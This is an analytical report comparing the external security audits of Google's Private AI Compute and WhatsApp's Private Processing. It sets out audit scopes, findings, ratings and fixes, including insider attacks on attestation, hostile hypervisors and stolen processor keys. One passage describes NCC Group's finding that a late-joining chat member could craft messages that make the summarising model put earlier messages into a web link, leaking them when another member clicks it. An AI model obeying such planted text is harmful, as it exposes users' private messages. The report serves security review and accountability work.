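An insider might also find private text in the error messages that Google's crash tool displays, and a developer allowed to use the tool would not have to break into anything to see it. Google replied that it removes such text automatically, relies on code review to detect anyone who bypasses the removal, and has automated tests to catch bugs.

These controls should deter an engineer acting alone, but they depend on an honest, attentive reviewer. The auditors saw no sensitive text in the error output and thought the removal system might be the reason. They still recommended that outside auditors evaluate the logging rules, which would be a better test than occasional checks of the output.

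### Eleven findings and their ratings

The auditors reported eleven findings and rated three medium, four low and four informational. The executive summary makes the most serious ones sound milder.

| Finding | Rating in the full table | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can exhaust a program's memory with queued messages | Medium | Part of a denial-of-service item with overall risk "Low" |
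| Attackers can do the same with attestation data | Medium | Part of the same item |
| Timing can link users to requests | Medium | Exploitability "Low" |
| The documentation of a function is wrong, and it may behave unexpectedly | Low | Not mentioned |
| The two sides do not verify a full record of how they set up their connection | Low | Overall risk "Low" |
| The check on phones' certificates is fragile | Low | Not mentioned |
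| A malicious app can use up a phone's certificate quota | Low | Part of the denial-of-service item |
| Google and a relay operator can jointly expose users | Informational | Not mentioned |
| Misuse of manufacturers' certificates can overload the service or lock out users | Informational | Not mentioned |
| Attestation of phones relies on keys that a determined owner might extract | Informational | Not mentioned |
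| The crash tool displays programs' error output | Informational | Not mentioned |

The executive summary uses the word "Low" three times and does not mention "Medium". For the timing attack, it gives the exploitability rating but omits the higher rating for overall risk. The two ratings are compatible, because exploitability is only one part of overall risk. For denial of service, meaning attacks that make a system unavailable, the summary groups three findings under an overall risk of "Low", although the table rates two of them medium. The effect on privacy is small, since those two findings threaten the service's availability and not the secrecy of requests.

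The auditors' "Low" exploitability rating for the timing attack is debatable. Under their definitions, "Low" is for attacks that need an implausible trick or are otherwise unlikely, while "Medium" includes attacks by people who already have privileged access, as an insider does. The auditors may have chosen "Low" because the attack also needs an unusually quiet moment or an unusual user.

All eleven findings have the status "Reported", and the auditors record no retest of any repair. They understood that Google was developing mitigations for the two memory problems, designing a fix for the incomplete connection record, and investigating the certificate quota. The largest risk they describe, Google's power to authorise a modified front end, is not in the table of findings. The auditors reasonably treat it as a property of the system rather than a flaw, but readers who judge an audit by its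 list of findings will miss it.

### How "reasonable coverage" became "validated"

NCC Group announced its work as "a series of reviews involving selected aspects" of the system, but Google wrote in its launch brief that an external auditor had "validated" the system's design. The brief links to the auditors' account but does not mention the exception for the whole organisation. Google told users in its launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, that the service "keeps your data isolated and private to you".

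The difference is clearest for non-targetability. Google claims in its brief that the relay stops attackers from linking a network address to a query, and that singling out one user's data is "computationally infeasible". The auditors described a timing attack, which they rated medium, that might single out a user without breaking any encryption. Google knew of the problem, since its engineers had told the auditors that timing attacks are inherent in this kind of design.

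Journalists repeated both versions. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the exception in full and mentioned the dependence on Borg Prime and proprietary hardware. It also reported that Google considered the timing risk low, although the auditors' overall rating was medium. TechInformed summarised Google's brief and added, without attributing the claim, that "an external auditor validated the initial system design". InfoQ (2025) presented the validation as NCC Group's own finding. Neither TechInformed nor InfoQ mentioned that the auditors thought Google could expose users' data if it decided to.

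### Making misuse visible to outsiders

If Google has to keep this power, outsiders might at least be able to see when it uses it. Anderson and colleagues say one of the system's aims is that third parties should easily be able to detect any departure from Google's claims. The 2025 version did not achieve this, because the phone relied on Borg Prime's approval and would have accepted a modified front end that had a fraudulent token. In its plans for later releases, Google acknowledged "the potential threat of undiscoverable modification of the system".

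The record that Google published in September 2026 could close much of that gap if phones check it without relying on Borg Prime. Google could then no longer secretly substitute a program. Every phone also has to see the same record, because otherwise Google could show one version to a targeted user and another to everyone else.

This would catch a substituted program, but not every kind of misuse. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation in general cannot guarantee that the approved software is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. Someone has to read the code to find them, and a deliberate flaw can look accidental. A record of software would also not reveal a hidden channel in the TPU. Where Google also supplies the phone's software, it could weaken the check, though the altered software would be on a device that its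 owner can examine.

Outsiders can detect some misuse after it happens. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes public logs that preserve attestation certificates and code changes, so that auditors can later establish what ran on a particular day. Miller also recounts how HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in TEEs. Such traps can reveal a leak that attestation misses, but only if the thief uses the fake secrets, so they would probably miss someone who quietly read one person's messages.

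These possibilities make it harder to accept the auditors' statement that Google had left out no commercially reasonable mitigation. Apple promises to publish all the software for its service on Google's machines, as it does for the version on its own chips, and to give researchers access to working servers. Google Cloud says that it and Apple built an open-source host stack, the software underneath the service, so that others could inspect it. The auditors wrote before that project, and Apple was still phasing in its full protections during the summer of 2026. The auditors may also have meant only measures that would take away Google's power, not measures that would expose its use. The statement is defensible on that narrow reading, but the auditors had just recommended more anonymisation, tests of the running system and an outside review of its logging rules.

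### What Google has done since the audit

In November 2025, Google promised to allow wider inspection of Private AI Compute's attestation evidence and code, commission more audits, and add the system to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Google has made the most progress on attestation, through the public record and the check on users' devices, though it is less clear whether outsiders can examine the programs that the record's entries refer to. Google has also kept its promise of further audits, at least for the planned memory, which Trail of Bits examined in September 2026.

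It is unclear whether flaws in Private AI Compute now qualify for Google's bug bounty. Arghire reported on Google's reward program for flaws in AI products in October 2025, a month before the promise, so the program's launch cannot have fulfilled it. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company paid researchers a record total of more than $17 million that year across all its programs, but that figure doesn't show whether Private AI Compute is covered. Pogorelec reports that in September 2026 Google invited the privacy community to review the system's architecture, security proofs and verification protocols, but the invitation does not by itself mean that Google will pay for any flaws reviewers find.

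The potential harm from a modified server is growing. In the version that NCC Group examined, a modified server could copy only the requests that arrived while it was running. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a memory feature for which a secure enclave on the server will temporarily decrypt saved information whenever the model needs it. If a phone accepted a modified program in that enclave, a single question could expose what the assistant had remembered from many earlier conversations.

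## WhatsApp Private Processing: which attackers two audits considered

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. But an AI model has to read a chat to summarise it, and Meta runs that model on its own servers. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, a system for running such models, and promised that nobody, including Meta, would be able to access the messages there. Meta hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine the system's security before launch. NCC Group also audited Google's Private AI Compute that year.

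The main difference from Google's 2025 design is that the phone checks the server's attestation itself, using a log that another company signs. Meta's engineers therefore cannot secretly approve a modified server on their own, but they might be able to with that company's help. Both audit teams assumed that the company would not help.

### How the phone checks the server

When a user asks for a summary, the WhatsApp app collects the unread messages and their senders' display names, but no pictures or recordings. The app gets a blinded token from Meta and sends the encrypted request through an oblivious relay run by Fastly, a company that delivers web traffic for other firms. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, revealing the token and an inner session that the gateway cannot decrypt.

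The inner session ends in a CVM called the Orchestrator, which runs on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, the feature Google uses for its front end. The Orchestrator sends the messages to a second CVM, where a model writes the summary. It then sends the summary to a third CVM, where another model checks it against Meta's standards. The two CVMs that run models also use NVIDIA H100 accelerators in a confidential computing mode, which encrypts data moving between the processor and the accelerator.

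The Orchestrator sends its attestation report when the phone connects. The app uses a built-in copy of AMD's root key to check that a genuine AMD processor signed the report. It also uses a built-in key from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to check that Cloudflare signed the measurement of the software. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending any messages. The phone doesn't check the other two CVMs, because the Orchestrator does that for it.

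Meta's engineers can easily get Cloudflare's signature by submitting a measurement of the software. The signature doesn't show that the software is harmless, but it creates a public record that outside researchers can investigate.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the Trail of Bits report, calls this standard "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. This is weaker than Meta's promise, because a malicious server could copy people's messages before anyone noticed. Discovery was also uncertain. Meta planned to publish the CVM software, but outsiders could not rebuild all of it from public source code, and Meta planned to show the model weights and prompts only to outside firms that had signed confidentiality agreements.

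The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. In NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) point out that Cloudflare signs and publishes the measurements without the usual cryptographic proof that they belong to an append-only record. They call some of Meta's terminology "slightly misleading". Hess and colleagues explain that Cloudflare could rewrite the log's history, because nothing links each edition of the log to the one before. But their executive summary describes the log as a "public append-only ledger".

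### Two audits of unfinished software

Six Trail of Bits consultants worked on the audit from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent 12 engineer-weeks (about 60 person-days), with two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application and CVM code. They spent another five days in April and May checking Meta's fixes. NCC Group spent 115 person-days over the first half of the year, including its checks of fixes, and brought in specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI.

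| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can attackers, including Meta's engineers, break the system's guarantees? | Does the system deliver seven assurances that Meta specified? |
| Access | Source code, documents and deployed machines | Source code, documents and development versions |
| Main methods | Code review, tests with modified hypervisors, automated tests with unusual input | Code review and some tests of running software |
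| Version | The system on Meta's internal network in February 2025 | Code from the start of the review |
| Third parties left out | Software from Fastly and Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA firmware and drivers | The four companies' services and procedures, and outside software that Meta's code uses |
| Other gaps | Physical tampering tests, unfinished features such as log filtering, most of the software that runs the models | Insiders who tamper with the build process, considered only briefly |

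NCC Group spent nearly twice as much time on its audit, but Trail of Bits produced better evidence about what a hostile administrator could do. Trail of Bits replaced the hypervisor with a modified one and tested whether the confidential virtual machine (CVM) could withstand it. It also asked more demanding questions, such as whether Meta could steer particular users to particular machines, and whether anyone could alter a CVM without the app, Fastly or independent auditors noticing.

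Both teams examined software that Meta was still changing. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code they read may differ from what Meta launched. Neither team's description of what it examined includes a version number or a measurement that an outsider could compare with the software now running.

The audits are also dated. Meta published its technical white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, in June 2025 and updated it in March and October 2026. The auditors looked at message summaries, but heise online's *Writing Help* reports that WhatsApp's writing assistance runs on the same system. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that private conversations with an AI do too.

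### The attackers in Trail of Bits' tables

Hess and colleagues list 15 threats within their scope and seven outside it. They put threats in the second list if the system had no technical defence against them, or if the defence lay outside the audit. "Out of scope" therefore doesn't mean unlikely. The main threats on each side are:

| Part of the system | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Engineers with lasting physical access; people who run their own programs beside a CVM to spy on it | Specialised physical attacks on chips in Meta's data centres |
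| Chip makers | None | A flaw that AMD or NVIDIA plants in its product; theft of either company's root key |
| Server software | Engineers who commit malicious code or deploy a malicious CVM | None |
| App | None | An outsider who breaks into the app stores' systems and sends different versions of WhatsApp to different users |
| Log | An engineer who registers malicious software; a Cloudflare employee who signs false entries alone | A Cloudflare employee who works with a Meta engineer |
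| Network | Attackers who reroute traffic inside or outside Meta | A Fastly employee who works with someone inside Meta's systems |
| Models | Engineers who install malicious weights; theft of the weights | Users who manipulate the model through the text of their messages |

The auditors took collusion within Meta seriously. Several of their examples begin with engineers who write a harmful change and approve it themselves. NCC Group's audit of Google had left out colluding insiders.

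Hess and colleagues don't list Meta's management as a separate attacker, but managers who wanted to read messages would need engineers to deploy malicious software, an attack the audit covers. A court order to Meta alone would probably work the same way, and the auditors consider outsiders with legal authority to demand surveillance. If a court ordered both Meta and Fastly to help, however, that would be the kind of collusion the auditors exclude.

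The auditors exclude an outsider who tampers with the app stores, but Meta writes the app and could release a version that skips the attestation check. Bakos Lang and colleagues say that users must trust Meta's process for building the app. They regard this as a risk of using WhatsApp at all, since the app already displays people's decrypted messages. That is fair, but the protection against Meta still depends on a program that Meta controls.

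### Physical access without attacks on the chips

The audits considered attacks by engineers who can touch the machines, but not physical attacks on the chips. They included these engineers because someone with access to a machine can do a great deal without damaging or probing its processor. An engineer could restart the machine with a malicious hypervisor, give the CVM a false time, or plug in a fake NVIDIA accelerator. Meta's software can be written to detect or withstand these attacks, so the auditors could test whether it did.

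In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a later account of the audit, Trail of Bits warns that any input the measurement doesn't cover can become a vulnerability. A CVM may start with exactly the approved software and then accept a harmful setting from the machine it runs on. Whoever controls that machine supplies many of the CVM's settings.

An attacker with physical access might briefly disturb the processor's power supply to make it skip a security check, or tamper with encrypted memory while the machine is running. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against someone who passively reads the memory, but not against all of these active attacks. Meta cannot fully correct that in its own software, so it has to rely on locks, guards and inspections, which the auditors did not examine. The auditors discuss the problem in an appendix, which a later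 section covers along with the research on such attacks.

This is a sensible way to divide up a short audit, but Meta's guards don't protect the data if Meta itself wants it. Hess and colleagues state in their summary that the system is secure only if nobody can extract secrets from any AMD processor a phone may connect to.

The exclusion covers only production machines in Meta's data centres. During the audit, the app accepted any genuine AMD processor, whoever owned it, so an attacker could take the secret signing key from a processor bought elsewhere and use it to make a fake server look genuine. Meta's guards could not prevent this because the processor would never have been in Meta's buildings. The auditors treated this attack as in scope and rated the missing check on the processor's identity as high severity.

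### Seven assurances and their conditions

NCC Group organised its conclusions around seven assurances that Meta wanted to give users. All its verdicts depend on Meta fixing the flaws the audit found, and most have a further condition.

| Meta's assurance | NCC Group's verdict | Condition or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user can start the service | Confirmed in the app's source code | The user has the authentic app |
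| Nobody else can access the data, including administrators and people with physical access | Confirmed for the software; hardware attacks "infeasible" | The logs include the processors' IDs; message sizes and timing may still reveal something |
| The service keeps no data, and a later break-in reveals no old messages | Confirmed | The software follows the encryption and AMD protocols correctly |
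| An attacker cannot single out a user | Targeted attacks are infeasible | Meta does not collude with a third party; phones get their relay encryption keys from a third party |
| Nobody can use the data for another purpose | The auditors found no way to do so in the source code | The AMD and NVIDIA protections work |
| The phone refuses to share data if the protections change | Depends mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technology | Both technologies are fairly new and have imperfect records |
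| Researchers can verify Meta's promises | Not fully achieved | Full verification would require open source code and attestation for every file |

The verdicts become less certain towards the end of the list. The auditors could confirm from the app's code that the service starts only when the user asks for it, but they couldn't confirm from any code that AMD's processors will withstand an unknown attack. They say they had enough access to reach high confidence in the last assurance, but that outsiders would have less. They also found that Meta still had to explain clearly which materials would be public, which would require a confidentiality agreement and which would stay secret.

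### "Infeasible", "improbable" and "viable"

The verdict on hardware attacks is the hardest to accept. In their executive summary, Bakos Lang and colleagues call such attacks infeasible as long as the logs include device IDs, the numbers that identify individual processors. In the chapter it summarizes, they call the attacks "improbable" and set a stricter condition, that someone must verify the IDs to ensure that only Meta's own processors are in use. Logging the IDs doesn't ensure this unless the phone or an auditor checks them. Later they write that attacks that disturb a chip to extract its secrets "remain a viable avenue of exploitation".

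They consider the attacks improbable because an attacker would need physical access, special equipment, time, perhaps some luck, and either expert skills or detailed inside knowledge. These are real obstacles for an outsider, but an engineer at Meta may already have the access and the knowledge. Meta's assurance also explicitly covers people with physical access, so the need for such access is a weak reason to say the assurance holds.

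A check on device IDs would stop an attacker who used a processor bought elsewhere, but not one who attacked a processor belonging to Meta, because that processor's ID would be on the list.

Even the logging was not in place when NCC Group checked in April 2025. The auditors marked the finding "Not Fixed" and wrote that Meta's plan would fully address it if carried out as described. Meta later replied that it now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. The published report includes that reply but no further test. The executive summary mentions one unfixed low-risk finding but doesn't explain that the verdict on hardware attacks depends on it.

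### What Fastly and Cloudflare could do

Fastly could help Meta work out who sent a request or steer that person's requests to a compromised server. Cloudflare could sign software and hide the entry from researchers, so phones would trust a server that nobody outside the two companies knew about. With help from both, Meta could read a chosen person's messages with little risk of discovery.

Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. They conclude that the protection ultimately depends on each company's fear that its reputation would suffer if someone exposed its part in an attack. As with Google's relay, that fear would offer little protection against a secret court order.

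Hess and colleagues place the contract with Fastly outside their scope. They describe the reliance on Cloudflare in a finding rated informational, and explain that they rated it so low because collusion between Cloudflare and Meta was out of scope. The auditors had agreed not to assess the danger of collusion, so the low rating doesn't mean they found it small.

A compromised server that could read the messages sent for a summary might learn who was in the chat without any collusion, because those messages include display names. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest that the app could remove more identifying details before sending the messages.

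### Why the ratings look so different

Trail of Bits reported 28 findings and rated eight of them high. NCC Group reported 21 and rated none above medium. heise online adds these up to 49 vulnerabilities, but the teams found several of the same problems independently, and 16 of the 49 findings are informational.

The two audits also use different rating systems. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits rate a flaw's severity separately from the difficulty of an attack, while Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group combine the two into an overall risk. For example, both teams found that the app did not properly check whether a processor had the latest security updates. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high in severity and high in difficulty. NCC Group rated its impact high but its exploitability low, which gave a low overall risk. The teams largely agreed about the flaw, although "high severity" sounds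 much more alarming than "low overall risk".

The two audits disagreed more about processors from outside Meta. Trail of Bits rated the missing identity check high in severity and only medium in difficulty, while NCC Group rated the overall risk low. Their choice of attacker probably explains part of the difference. NCC Group noted that an attacker with a stolen signing key would also have to get past the encryption that ends at Meta's gateway. That is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but a much smaller one for the engineers in Trail of Bits' example, who already work inside Meta's network.

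NCC Group was stricter than Trail of Bits on at least one issue, the app's failure to reject old approvals for server software. NCC Group rated the risk medium because an attacker could keep using a version with known flaws, while Trail of Bits rated it informational.

### What each report leaves out

Both teams concluded that the design could keep messages hidden from Meta's staff if its conditions were met. Hess and colleagues "did not find any indication that user data is available to Meta" during processing. Both teams urged Meta to publish more source code and work towards reproducible builds, so that outsiders would depend less on hired auditors.

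In NCC Group's report, Bakos Lang and colleagues say that they did not consider in depth an employee who could tamper with the software before it runs by pushing code into the build process. Hess and colleagues did, and found that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would be very unlikely to discover. Hess and colleagues also ran most of the tests with a hostile hypervisor, which showed that the approved software could be vulnerable to attack by the machine it ran on.

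Trail of Bits did not review the filter that is supposed to keep private text out of the logs leaving a CVM. NCC Group did, and found weaknesses in it. Trail of Bits also excluded messages that manipulate the model. NCC Group examined these and described how a person who joined a chat late could make the model put earlier messages into a web link. If another member clicked the link, the attacker would receive the messages. Meta responded by making links in summaries unclickable.

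Both teams excluded AMD's own procedures, but NCC Group's Bakos Lang and colleagues explain more fully the trust placed in AMD. They write that AMD keeps copies of the secrets used to make its processors' signing keys. Someone who obtained those copies, by breaking into AMD or with its help, could forge attestation reports without touching a processor.

According to NCC Group, users must still trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into software that outsiders cannot inspect, to tightly control who can use its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Trail of Bits describes most of the same dependencies, but less clearly, spreading them across its threat tables, findings and appendices.

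## WhatsApp Private Processing: the flaws found and the fixes checked

Both audit teams could read Meta's source code, and many of the flaws they found were missing checks that the design called for. For example, according to Meta's design documents, a phone should reject outdated approvals for server software. Each approval included a date, but Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group found that the app never checked it, which they could not have discovered from the documents alone.

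The flaws would mainly have helped attackers inside Meta. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits describe an attack for 19 of their 28 findings, and in 18 of those the attacker works at Meta. In the other, an outsider stores encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it with a future quantum computer.

Meta fixed most of the serious flaws before launch, and both teams checked the fixes. The table shows the number of findings by final status.

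| Rating | Trail of Bits: resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved | NCC Group: fixed | Not fixed | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

### Attestations and approvals that stayed valid too long

At the time of the audits, a server could send the same attestation report to every phone. The phone accepted any valid report as describing the machine it had connected to, so an attacker who broke into a CVM once could copy its report and the matching private key, and then impersonate WhatsApp's server from an ordinary computer. The CVM replaced its key every five minutes, but each certificate was valid for a year, so a stolen key could have remained useful for that long.

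Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high because it made other attacks much more practical. Many attacks on AMD processors are unreliable or require physical access, so an engineer would struggle to repeat them unnoticed in a working data centre. With this flaw, an attacker would have needed to succeed only once, in a private laboratory. Meta first cut the certificates' lifetime to ten minutes. It then prevented replay by having each phone send a random number for the hardware to include in its report.

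The app's failure to reject outdated approvals had a similar effect, because an engineer could have kept running software with a known security hole. Meta could have blocked the old version by updating the app, but Bakos Lang and colleagues note that an update can take up to three months to reach users' phones.

Approvals now expire, but the two teams recorded different limits. On 10 April 2025, NCC Group found a 90-day limit for every type of approval, while Trail of Bits gives three weeks for CVM software. Meta may have shortened the limit after NCC Group's check. Even three weeks is a long time for phones to accept software with a known security flaw, and NCC Group noted that limits of about one week are common for similar certificates.

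A CVM also has to check the approvals of other CVMs, but the machine it runs on controls its clock. A hostile host could set the clock back and make an expired approval look current. The CVM now uses the later of its own time and the time on the user's phone.

### A version number supplied by the firmware

AMD regularly fixes security flaws in its processors' firmware, so the app required a minimum version. The app read the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. An attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could make it report the latest version, and the phone would accept it.

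The phone already had better evidence of the firmware versions in a certificate from AMD. AMD derives each signing key from a secret in the processor and the version numbers of its firmware, and the certificate states which versions the key belongs to. Old firmware normally cannot produce the key for a newer version. The app now checks that the versions in the report match those in the certificate, which the attacker cannot alter.

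### Settings and hardware tables outside the measurement

Meta's CVMs read a settings file from the host machine, and the measurement did not cover that file. Hess and colleagues found that an engineer who controlled the host could use the file to make the CVM run extra code with full privileges. The phone would still receive an approved measurement while the extra code copied users' messages. The CVM now accepts only a fixed list of settings, each no longer than 50 characters and free of characters that could have a special meaning to the software.

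NCC Group's consultants, Bakos Lang and colleagues, examined the same file and thought it much less dangerous. They noticed that someone could change the network addresses and port numbers in it without affecting attestation, and rated both the impact and the exploitability low. They don't mention that the file could also introduce code. Meta's fix dealt with both problems, but a client who had hired only NCC Group might have given the fix a low priority.

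The hypervisor also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the computer's hardware and can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The measurement did not cover these tables either, so a malicious hypervisor could use them to describe a fake device with access to the CVM's private memory. Hess and colleagues confirmed the problem by using a table to write a harmless marker into a CVM's memory.

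Meta replaced the program that starts the CVM with one based on Project Oak's open-source code. The new program compares the tables with an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement that the phone checks. A changed table fails the comparison, and changing the expected hash changes the measurement. Hess and colleagues also recommended publishing the tables themselves.

NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could attach network cards to a CVM, which switched them on automatically. An attacker who had already compromised the CVM could have used one to send data out. Meta added rules that stop the CVM from creating these connections.

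### Encryption keys that could identify one user

The phone encrypts each request with the public key of Meta's gateway. It used to fetch that key from Meta every day while logged in to WhatsApp, so Meta knew which user was asking for it. If Meta gave one user a different key, it could recognise that user's requests at the gateway, even though they arrived through Fastly's relay without a name or network address.

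Hess and colleagues found two similar weaknesses in the blinded tokens. Meta could give a user a unique key for checking tokens, or deliberately return a faulty token and recognise it when the user tried to use it. Either weakness would have let engineers direct one person's requests to a compromised machine, which the relay and the tokens are supposed to prevent, though neither would have revealed the text of a message.

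Fastly now gives the app the keys for both the gateway and the tokens, so Meta no longer decides which user receives which key. Meta signs the keys, which prevents Fastly from substituting its own. The token server must also prove that it used the correct key. Fastly could still help Meta by giving different keys to different users, but users already had to trust Fastly not to collude with Meta.

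### Checks that did not stop the connection

Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the app checked a server's approval if the server sent one, but otherwise connected without it. A comment in the code showed that Meta's developers already planned to remove this exception. NCC Group rated the impact high but the overall risk low. The overall rating seems too low, because an engineer able to run modified server software could have avoided the log. The app now ends the connection if the approval is missing.

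Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including logs for testing, and the phone accepted an approval from any of them. An engineer could have registered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high severity. The app now accepts only logs on a trusted list. Hess and colleagues marked the issue as resolved but recommended that the phone also specify the type of CVM it should reach. NCC Group was satisfied with how Meta had grouped the logs by type.

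Inside the CVM, a separate program checked the approvals for the model's weights and prompts. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the check failed as it should, but the main service started anyway. They tested Meta's fix and confirmed that the service no longer starts when the check fails.

In its April 2026 article, Trail of Bits suggests that Meta could have caught many of the flaws by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input. For example, testing these checks with a valid approval would have succeeded every time, so the developers needed to try a missing, misplaced or incorrect one.

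### The missing check on the accelerators

Meta had switched on the confidential mode of its NVIDIA accelerators, but the CVM did not verify that the device it was connected to was a genuine accelerator in that mode. An engineer could have attached a device that impersonated an accelerator, recorded the messages and passed them on to a real one. Hess and colleagues rated the missing check as high severity.

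They later marked it as resolved. Before starting the main service, the CVM now uses NVIDIA's software to verify attestation reports from the accelerators and the switches that connect them. Meta built the expected measurements into the CVM and planned to add checks for revoked certificates later. Hess and colleagues had originally recommended these checks as well, and they still wanted another review of accelerator attestation once Meta had fully implemented it.

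NCC Group's 21 findings don't include this flaw. The closest is an informational note that Meta's diagrams omitted the connections to NVIDIA's verification servers. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that NVIDIA has not publicly documented how its attestation works, so outsiders have to trust NVIDIA even when the check is done correctly.

### Processors outside Meta's control

During the audits, the app accepted any genuine AMD processor, even one from outside Meta. An attacker who wanted to impersonate Meta's server didn't necessarily have to break into a processor. Hess and colleagues report that signing keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those processors.

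Most of Meta's other fixes don't stop someone who has a working signing key. That person can create a new attestation report for every phone, so the random number offers no protection. The version check blocks keys that belong to outdated firmware, but researchers have extracted keys for any firmware version from one older generation of AMD processors.

Hess and colleagues suggested that the app include a list of Meta's processors, or that Meta issue a certificate to each of its machines so the phone could refuse any machine without one. In the longer term, they wanted outside inspectors to confirm that the approved processors were physically protected.

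Meta's fix was more limited. Meta now records each processor's identity when its machine first joins the system, so it can detect an unexpected change later. This doesn't help if someone tampered with the processor before then. Meta also publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in a Cloudflare log. Outsiders can use the log to see which processors Meta has approved, but not where a processor is or whether anyone has extracted its key.

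Meta replied that publishing these identities provides "sufficient protection" and lets outsiders check for keys known to be compromised. It said a future design would include cryptographic proof of each machine's identity and fully resolve the issue. Hess and colleagues left the issue as partly resolved because Meta's process does not fully establish where its processors came from or whether they are intact.

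Their caution seems justified, because neither team reports a test showing that phones check the published identities. If phones don't check them, someone could detect an attack only afterwards, by comparing the log with the processors that phones had connected to.

### Software that outsiders cannot rebuild

In February 2025, even Meta would have struggled to detect malicious code in the approved software. Its engineers manually compiled the program that starts the CVM and stored it in an internal folder, from which the deployment process retrieved it. A developer with access to the folder could have replaced the program without a second person's approval or a lasting record of the change. Hess and colleagues warn that altering one instruction in one program could be enough to create a backdoor.

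Meta has improved its internal controls considerably, and a lone engineer would find it much harder to insert an altered program unnoticed. Every program in the CVM now either comes from source code with a recorded history or must match a hash in a list that also has a recorded history. Automated systems build the software and verify its origin. Meta also moved the CVM that runs the summarising model to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

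Outsiders still could not build an identical CVM from published source code. They could examine the finished programs that Meta planned to release, but this is much slower than reading source code, and a small backdoor is easy to miss. Hess and colleagues therefore marked the issue as only partly resolved and concluded that outside reviewers "cannot gain full assurance" from the source code alone. Meta replied that it was working towards "greater build reproducibility" to make outside audits easier.

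The fix protects better against a rogue employee than against Meta itself, because Meta runs the build system, chooses who can approve changes and decides what source code to publish.

Hess and colleagues also recommended a maximum delay between when a version enters the log and when Meta releases it for inspection. Without a deadline, phones could trust new software long before researchers could examine it. If Meta had to withhold a version, for instance while dealing with a security hole, Hess and colleagues wanted an independent firm to review the changes and publish its conclusions.

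### What Meta left open

Meta did not repair eight of Trail of Bits' findings. It gave a reason or a future plan for each.

| Unresolved issue | Rating | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and location can help narrow down who sent a request | Informational | It planned to change how the app fetches tokens and expected heavier traffic to make attacks difficult |
| The app can log sensitive data | Low | It relies on code review and on limiting the data it collects |
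| Other data about users can help link them to requests | Informational | It had seen no evidence that its logs could be used in this way |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt stored traffic | Informational | It was working on quantum-resistant encryption |
| The length of an encrypted answer can reveal information | Low | An attack would be sophisticated and reveal very little |
| The hashes of private files do not cover their names | Low | The files cannot introduce unapproved code, and internal controls limit the risk |
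| Memory access patterns may reveal a user's text | Informational | It would follow research and continue to strengthen its systems |
| The transparency log depends on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational | Future versions would not rely on trust in one outside company |

The app's logging flaw was rated low but may be more serious. When the server returned certain errors, the Android app could write the decrypted reply to a log and send that log to Meta, bypassing the TEE's protection. Meta engineers with the right permissions could search such logs as readable text, and Meta planned to keep some of the data for 90 days. Hess and colleagues consider the reply potentially sensitive because it comes from the protected server.

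The rating for memory access is also easy to misunderstand. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into short pieces and looks up each one in memory. A hostile host that watched those lookups might be able to work out some of the words. Hess and colleagues did not test such an attack and recommended further investigation to determine the risk. They rated the issue informational, meaning it poses no immediate risk, although their rating system included "Undetermined" for such cases.

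The published hash didn't cover the names of the private files, which contain the model's weights and prompts, so an engineer could rename approved files to make the CVM use one in place of another. The audit report's executive summary lists this issue as resolved, but its table of findings and its account of the repairs list it as unresolved. The worst attack depended on a file format that could contain executable code, and Meta had stopped using that format, which reduces the remaining danger.

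NCC Group's four accepted risks include the length of encrypted messages, which both teams had found. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended a way of padding messages that would increase their size by about 12% on average. Meta decided that the leak was too small to justify the work. The other accepted risks would mainly help someone who had already broken into a CVM:

- the CVM kept a private key in readable form;
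- some of its software lacked standard protections against memory errors;
- an intruder could temporarily change files throughout the system.

Bakos Lang and colleagues retested these four issues and recorded each as "Not Fixed". The final status of each became "Risk Accepted" because Meta had decided to live with the risk.

### What "resolved" certifies

Trail of Bits spent five person-days checking the fixes, or about a quarter of a day for each of the 20 issues that Meta had fully or partly resolved. Hess and colleagues describe this work as a review of specific code and settings, "not comprehensive analysis of the system".

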